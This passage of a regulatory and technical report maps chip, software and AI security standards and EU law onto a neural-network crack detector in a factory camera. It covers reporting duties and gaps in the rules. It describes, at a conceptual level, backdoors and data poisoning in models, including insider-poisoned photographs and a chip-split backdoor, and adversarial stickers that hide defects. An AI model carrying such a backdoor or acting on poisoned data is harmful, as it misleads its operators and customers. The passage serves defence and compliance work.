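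Low concern may also have causes other than ignorance. Participants who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners may worry little because companies give outsiders little access to their models. But in the clearest poisoning case, the labellers already had access through their job.

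Engineers can report attacks that didn't happen and miss ones that did. They may blame an attacker for an ordinary error, as may have happened with the self-driving vehicles. They may also blame the lighting for a missed crack when someone has tampered with the model, because the missed crack looks the same in both cases.

Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that existing systems for reporting security incidents and AI failures don't capture what is specific to attacks on AI. They propose a common, machine-readable format based on interviews with experts. A chip company could use this format to record which version of a model failed and how the company ruled out a faulty lamp as the cause.

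Researchers surveying chip companies could learn more by asking engineers which attacks they would notice than by asking which they have seen. For example, they could ask whether the factory X-rays a random sample of the chips that its detector passes, and whether it can trace each training photograph to the person who labelled it. If the answer to both is no, an engineer's report of no attacks on the detector is little evidence that none occurred.

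## Standards and law: what each kind of system must do

Most precautions against poisoned, stolen or altered models are voluntary, so engineers take them mainly when customers, certification schemes or laws require them. For example, a factory that never X-rays the chips its crack detector passes is probably breaking no rule. Meeting a requirement isn't evidence that a product is harder to attack.

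### The texts and their legal force

Some of the texts concern chips, chip factories or software in general. PSA Certified tests chips and devices against a list of security goals. SEMI, the trade association for the chip-manufacturing supply chain, publishes two security standards for factory equipment, E187 and E188. *Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile*, which Lynn, Baks and colleagues (2025) drafted for NIST, is a guide for chip factories. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network.

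The others concern AI. NIST's AI 100-2 classifies attacks on models and gives them common names. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) in 2025. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has published guidance (ITSP.80.101) on AI that runs on or near the device that collects the data, as in the camera.

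| Text | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PSA Certified | voluntary, unless a customer insists | in use |
| SEMI E187 and E188 | voluntary, unless a purchase contract includes them | published in 2022 |
| NIST's semiconductor profile | voluntary | draft of February 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | EU law | reporting duties apply since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
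| NIST AI 100-2 | none, because it sets no requirements | current edition from March 2025 |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | voluntary | preliminary draft of December 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | voluntary | adopted on 8 December 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | EU law, for high-risk systems only | applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| ITSP.80.101 | guidance | in effect since 15 July 2026 |

Both NIST profiles are still drafts. According to Semiconductor Digest, NIST planned to release the final draft of the semiconductor profile between April and June 2025. It then extended the comment period to 30 July, and NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Semiconductor Manufacturing* still describes the work as under way. Comments on the AI profile closed in January 2026, and in mid-November NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST now uses "SI",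 for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI", so the same document may appear under two names.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and a year later for AI that forms part of certain regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

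Companies don't have to follow ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, despite its "EN" label. National standards bodies did have to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards by 30 September 2026. When the European Commission has linked a European standard to a law, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with that law. The Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind EN 304 223, so a company that follows it doesn't seem to gain that presumption under the AI Act.

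### Requirements for chips and ordinary software

PSA Certified's goals match the classic chain of checks. A chip needs a unique identity, secure boot, secure updates, protection against rollback, isolation between programs, protected storage and attestation. The scheme also specifies the attacker, which varies by level, so a certificate is only meaningful together with its level. At the first level, the chip company fills in a questionnaire, which a laboratory reviews. At the second, the laboratory attacks the chip through software, and at the third it also uses physical attacks such as fault injection.

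SEMI's standards address a different danger, that a new machine brings malware into the factory. In August 2018 a virus spread through factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC after a mistake in installing software on a new tool. E187 requires suppliers to deliver equipment with an operating system that still receives patches, secure network settings, protection against malware, and security logs. E188 adds scans for malware and known vulnerabilities before delivery. Both standards are useful for a camera that runs Linux, but a malware scanner looks for harmful programs, so it would pass a crack detector with a backdoor in its weights, which are only numbers.

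An annex to the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect the confidentiality and integrity of stored data, and make it possible to install security updates. They must also keep a list of software components, test the product regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay. The Act lets manufacturers choose their own techniques, such as secure boot, based on a written risk assessment. They must justify leaving out any requirement they consider inapplicable.

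Makers must support a product for at least five years, unless people will use it for less time. The support period should reflect how long the product is likely to stay in use, so the maker of a camera that lasts ten years should expect to support it for about ten. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release.

The Act's identity requirements are weaker than PSA Certified's. The Act requires a product to have a type, batch or serial number, or some other identifying mark, but a counterfeiter can copy a number onto a fake. A chip that meets PSA Certified's goal can prove its identity by signing a fresh challenge.

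### Duties that already apply

The rules for the bodies that will assess products have applied since 11 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Since 11 September, manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as a break-in at the server that distributes its updates. These reporting duties cover products that were already on sale, but the rest of the Act will apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them.

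Suppose attackers bypass the camera's signature check and install their own firmware at a customer's factory. If the maker becomes aware of this at noon on Monday, it must send an early warning by noon on Tuesday and a fuller notification by noon on Thursday. Both go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available or, for a severe incident, a month after the second notification. The maker must also tell the affected customers.

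The reporting period starts when the maker is reasonably certain, after a quick initial assessment, that the event has happened, according to the Commission's guidance as summarised in Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the authorities are expected to rely on it to interpret the rules consistently.

National market surveillance authorities will enforce the Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. But the article on fines isn't among the parts that apply early, so EU-level fines for failing to report seem to start only in December 2027.

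### What the AI texts add

ETSI's standard has 13 principles, ranging from staff training to disposal. Provisions worded with "shall" are mandatory for a company that claims to follow the standard, while those worded with "should" are recommendations. The company that runs an AI system "shall" log what the system and its users do. It "should" analyse those logs for signs of poisoning or changing data and monitor the model's performance over time. The factory could therefore meet every mandatory provision on monitoring by storing logs without analysing them.

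ETSI's provisions on training data are similarly uneven. Developers must keep an audit trail for their datasets and document the source of any public data. According to the standard, poisoned data is often discovered only after training, if at all. Yet ETSI only recommends recording the details that would help most in tracing it, such as the address of each web page and the date of collection. The provision on public data also doesn't cover the malicious layout designer's examples, which came from inside the company. The general audit trail covers them, but ETSI doesn't require it to name who supplied each one.

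Developers must also publish hashes of the model files they release, so that others can check the files' authenticity. A hash alone isn't enough, because an attacker who replaces a model on a website can also replace the hash next to it. The customer needs a signature or another trusted source for the hash.

The ETSI standard is both strict and vague about attacks. It requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it names no type of attack, no success rate and no test. Nobody could meet this requirement literally for an ordinary neural network, and a later provision accepts that a higher level of risk will remain despite the controls. None of the provisions mentions side channels or fault injection. Developers who let customers reach a model through an API (an interface for other programs) must apply controls against attacks made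 through it, such as a limit on the query rate. These controls don't protect the model in a camera from a rival who buys the camera, because the rival can attack the model without using an API.

Of these texts, only Article 15 of the AI Act makes an error rate part of a legal duty. Providers of high-risk systems must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum accuracy or test size. A provider could test 200 cracked chips and state a miss rate of 3%, although the true rate might be more than twice that.

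The same article separates robustness, which concerns errors and faults, from cybersecurity, which concerns outsiders who try to change how the system behaves. The glare that hides a crack is a robustness failure if a badly placed lamp causes it and a cybersecurity failure if someone causes it on purpose, even though the photograph may be identical. Cybersecurity measures must cover, where appropriate, poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained models, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

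A high-risk AI product that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and the manufacturer's declaration shows the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. This rule does not cover the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements. Further guidance on how the two laws fit together may follow, according to Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

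The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the most practical advice for a device like the camera. It recommends signing models and configuration files, checking the signatures before loading, and encrypting the model so that a copied file won't work on another device. It also recommends checking integrity continuously, which secure boot doesn't do. Continuous checks would help against weights that change in memory after startup. For disposal, it suggests destroying the encryption keys and revoking the device's credentials.

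Its advice to set alarms for shifts in a model's outputs would work less well here, because the share of chips that the crack detector flags would hardly change if its miss rate doubled.

NIST's AI 100-2 helps engineers describe an attack consistently and warns that known defences have limits. ETSI refers readers to the 2023 edition, but a company can follow ETSI's standard without reading that edition. The draft by Megas and colleagues covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first of these concerns requirements for the model itself.

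### Which requirements appear where

The table leaves out the two draft NIST profiles and AI 100-2, which don't impose requirements. The Canadian entries are advice.

| Requirement | Texts on chips and ordinary software | Texts on AI | Demanded for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | PSA Certified: an identity the chip can prove. Cyber Resilience Act: a type, batch or serial number | Canadian Centre: a unique identity for each AI system | both |
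| Secure update | PSA Certified: signed updates and no rollback. SEMI: a supported operating system. Cyber Resilience Act: security updates throughout the support period | ETSI: updates "where possible". Canadian Centre: only signed models may run | both |
| Vulnerability handling | Cyber Resilience Act: fixing and reporting. SEMI: a scan before delivery | ETSI: a public disclosure policy and an incident plan. AI Act: responses to attacks on models | both |
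| Data provenance | none for training data, though the Cyber Resilience Act requires a list of software components | ETSI: an audit trail for datasets. Canadian Centre: a bill of materials for models, where possible | AI |
| Robustness testing | Cyber Resilience Act: regular security tests, but no error rate | ETSI: security tests before release. AI Act: stated accuracy and resistance to misleading inputs. Canadian Centre: tests with deceptive inputs | AI, while security testing applies to both |
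| Monitoring after release | SEMI and Cyber Resilience Act: security logs | ETSI: logs required, performance checks recommended. Canadian Centre: checks for drift and unusual outputs | both, but performance only for AI |
| Protection of weights | PSA Certified's camera profile: the network as an asset. Cyber Resilience Act: stored data in general | ETSI: "proportionate protections" if the weights could be confidential. Canadian Centre: signing and encryption | both, but most explicitly for AI |
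| Disposal | Cyber Resilience Act: users can erase their data and settings | ETSI: secure deletion. Canadian Centre: destruction of keys | both |

The disposal requirements protect different people. The Cyber Resilience Act lets the factory erase its own photographs and settings from the camera before selling it. The model weights belong to the maker, who also wants them erased, and only the AI texts directly address erasing them.

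ETSI's requirement to delete a retired system's data could conflict with the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires each security update to stay available for ten years. The conflict would arise if the maker had shipped a retrained detector as a security update. ETSI requires deletion only of "applicable" data, so the maker could probably keep the update. If a later version fixed a dangerous flaw, the maker would still need to stop cameras from installing the older one.

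### The camera under these texts

If the maker sells a camera in the EU in January 2027, it must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from the first day. The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies to that camera only if someone substantially modifies it. Fixing a security flaw shouldn't count as such a modification. Retraining the network to find scratches as well as cracks might, because a change to the product's intended purpose can bring it under the whole Act. Cameras that the maker first sells in January 2028 must meet all the requirements.

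The Act treats the camera's parts more strictly than the camera. Processors with security functions are on its list of important products, whose makers must apply approved standards in full or have an outside body assess the product. Secure elements are on a shorter list of critical products. The factory camera is probably on neither list, so its maker can assess it without an outside body. A product's category depends on its core function, according to the consultancy Thomas Murray's summary of the Commission's guidance. Adding a neural network to the camera therefore doesn't by itself move it into a stricter category.

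The AI Act's high-risk rules probably don't apply either, because inspecting chips isn't one of the uses on its list. They would apply if the factory used the same camera to rate the performance of workers beside the conveyor belt, since the list includes monitoring and evaluating employees. The provider would then have to state the system's accuracy and protect it against poisoned data. The high-risk rules are based on how a model's mistakes could affect people, so they may not cover a detector that misses thousands of faulty chips.

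AI that helps design chips is even less regulated. A design program sold to run on engineers' own computers falls under the Cyber Resilience Act if it can connect to a network. Software that customers reach only through a browser generally doesn't, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. Many companies offer language models that way. The Act also doesn't cover a hotspot detector that a chip company trains for its own engineers, because the company never puts it on the market. Chip design isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list either. For the poisoned layouts and the sabotaged RTL code, only voluntary documents recommend protecting the training data.

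The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests testing its advice on one real device by answering four questions: what the device decides by itself, which inputs influence the decision, what happens if it fails, and what people can fall back on. The camera decides which chips to reject. Its inputs are the photograph and, less obviously, the 0.5 threshold and the exposure rule. If it fails, cracked chips reach customers. The fallback is the electrical test, which is weak because it may well miss a hairline crack that breaks a connection only after months of heating and cooling. In that case, the Centre advises adding safeguards that don't depend on the AI, and the obvious one for this factory is X-raying a sample of chips.

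### When the fault is in the weights

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition isn't limited to code, so a neural network's tendency to misread certain pictures could count. The Act also bars manufacturers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Because specialists know that neural networks have this weakness, a strict reading would prevent anyone from selling the crack detector.

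The word "exploitable" limits the requirement to weaknesses that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions. For a camera above a conveyor belt, that probably includes a network that misses cracks when someone adds a small sticker, but probably not one that fails only when an attacker controls every pixel. The maker can find out whether its network has such weaknesses only by trying the attacks, and the Act doesn't specify how thoroughly it must test.

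The reporting duty is narrower still. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the weakness without the system owner's permission, so a flaw that nobody has used in an attack doesn't trigger it, as Mondaq explains. Four invented cases show where this leaves the camera's maker. (The answers are readings of the text, not rulings by a court.)

The first is the detector's ordinary 3% miss rate, which involves no attacker and which the maker doesn't have to report. In the second, a researcher publishes a sticker pattern that hides cracks. The maker may report this, but doesn't have to unless someone has used it maliciously.

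In the third case, a supplier puts the pattern on cracked chips to get them past the factory's inspection. This looks like active exploitation, and the maker should send a warning within 24 hours. A lawyer could object that the supplier never broke into anything, since the factory itself put the chips under the camera.

In the last case, an insider's poisoned photographs have given every camera a backdoor. One definition of a severe incident involves malicious code, which poorly describes a file of numbers. The other covers anything that could harm the product's ability to protect the integrity of important functions. This definition fits better, although the camera's signature check would have worked perfectly throughout.

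Even a clear duty to report doesn't help if nobody notices the attack. The maker usually depends on its customers for evidence, and the Act doesn't require the factory to look for any. If the factory watches only the share of rejected chips, it could take more than a week to notice that the miss rate has doubled, and the 24-hour reporting period wouldn't have started during that time.

The law's rules on repair also fit neural networks poorly. Manufacturers have to provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible, so that customers can install a fix without accepting other changes. This separation usually isn't feasible for a fault in the weights, because retraining can change the network's answer to any photograph. ETSI is more realistic. It requires updates only "where possible", asks developers to plan for cases where they can't provide an update, and recommends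 testing a major update as if it were a new model.

It is also unclear whether weights belong on the list of software components. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a component as software or hardware, and software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". A weights file in a safe format contains no code. The camera must still be secure whether or not weights count as a component, but a supplier that sells only weights could argue that it doesn't sell a product under the Act. The Commission can specify what the list must contain, and it could settle part of this question by requiring it to include models.

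### Chip, model and camera from three companies

Typically, one company sells the chip, another trains the crack detector, and a third builds the camera and sells it to the factory. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The camera's maker is therefore responsible for the whole camera. Components sold separately also count as products, as Mondaq notes, so the chip company has its own duties. ETSI instead assigns duties by role, and one company can have several roles.

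| Part | Supplier | Under the Cyber Resilience Act | Role in ETSI's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chip | chip company | manufacturer of the chip | none, unless it also adapts the network |
| Published network that the detector is based on | a group that gives it away | usually no manufacturer's duties | developer |
| Crack detector | model company | manufacturer, if the model counts as software | developer |
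| Finished camera | camera maker | manufacturer of the whole camera | developer, if it adapts or compiles the network |
| Production line | factory | no duties as a user | system operator, and data custodian if it controls the photographs |

The camera's maker must exercise due diligence when it builds in other companies' components, including free ones. If it finds a vulnerability in one, it has to tell whoever makes or maintains that component, fix the problem in its own product and share the fix where appropriate. These duties work well for a flaw in the accelerator's driver, but with a free neural network from a public repository, there may be nobody to tell, and the camera's maker may lack the training data needed to fix it.

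ETSI requires developers who can't resolve a threat to tell the system operators, who must pass the information on to end users. The model company would therefore have to warn the factory that glare can hide cracks, and the factory could change its lighting. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to give users security instructions, but it is worded for ordinary products.

ETSI's list of roles doesn't include a company that only sells a standard accelerator, so nobody has to tell the model's developer about a change to the chip's rounding or memory protection. A malicious chip company could exploit this gap with a backdoor like HAMLOCK, which is split between the network and the chip. ETSI requires operators to test a system before they deploy it and to rerun evaluations on models they plan to use, but it doesn't specify that they should do this on the production chip with the compiled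 weights. A factory will do so anyway if it tests the finished camera, but not if it relies on the developer's results.

Contracts can fill some of these gaps. The camera's maker can require the chip company to announce changes to its compiler, and the model company to keep its training photographs for as long as the camera is supported. The camera's maker should also set a deadline for both companies to pass on reports of attacks. The 24 hours allowed by law start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of an attack, so if the model company holds a customer's complaint for a month, the camera's maker can legally report the attack a month late.

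### Evidence on compliance

Very little public evidence shows how many companies meet any of these requirements, and even less shows whether meeting them reduces attacks. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties haven't started, two of the NIST texts are drafts, and the ETSI standard and the Canadian guidance are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. ETSI has published a separate method for assessing conformance, which could show that a company has the required documents and processes, but a company that has them can still ship a poisoned model.

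Older evidence suggests that many products would not have met these requirements. The audits found unprotected models in phone apps and poorly separated programs on accelerators, and most organisations in Microsoft's 2020 interviews lacked the tools to secure their models. None of these studies measured compliance with a particular standard, and companies may have improved since.

Certificates give somewhat better evidence, because an independent laboratory has tried to break the product. But a PSA certificate covers only the attackers considered at one certification level and the version the laboratory tested. It doesn't show how often a neural network running on the chip gives the wrong answer.

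The new reports to ENISA should eventually provide better data. The agency must analyse them every two years, with the first analysis due by September 2028. But it can count attacks on models only if manufacturers report them, and a manufacturer that regards an attack that misleads a detector as an ordinary error will have no reason to report it.
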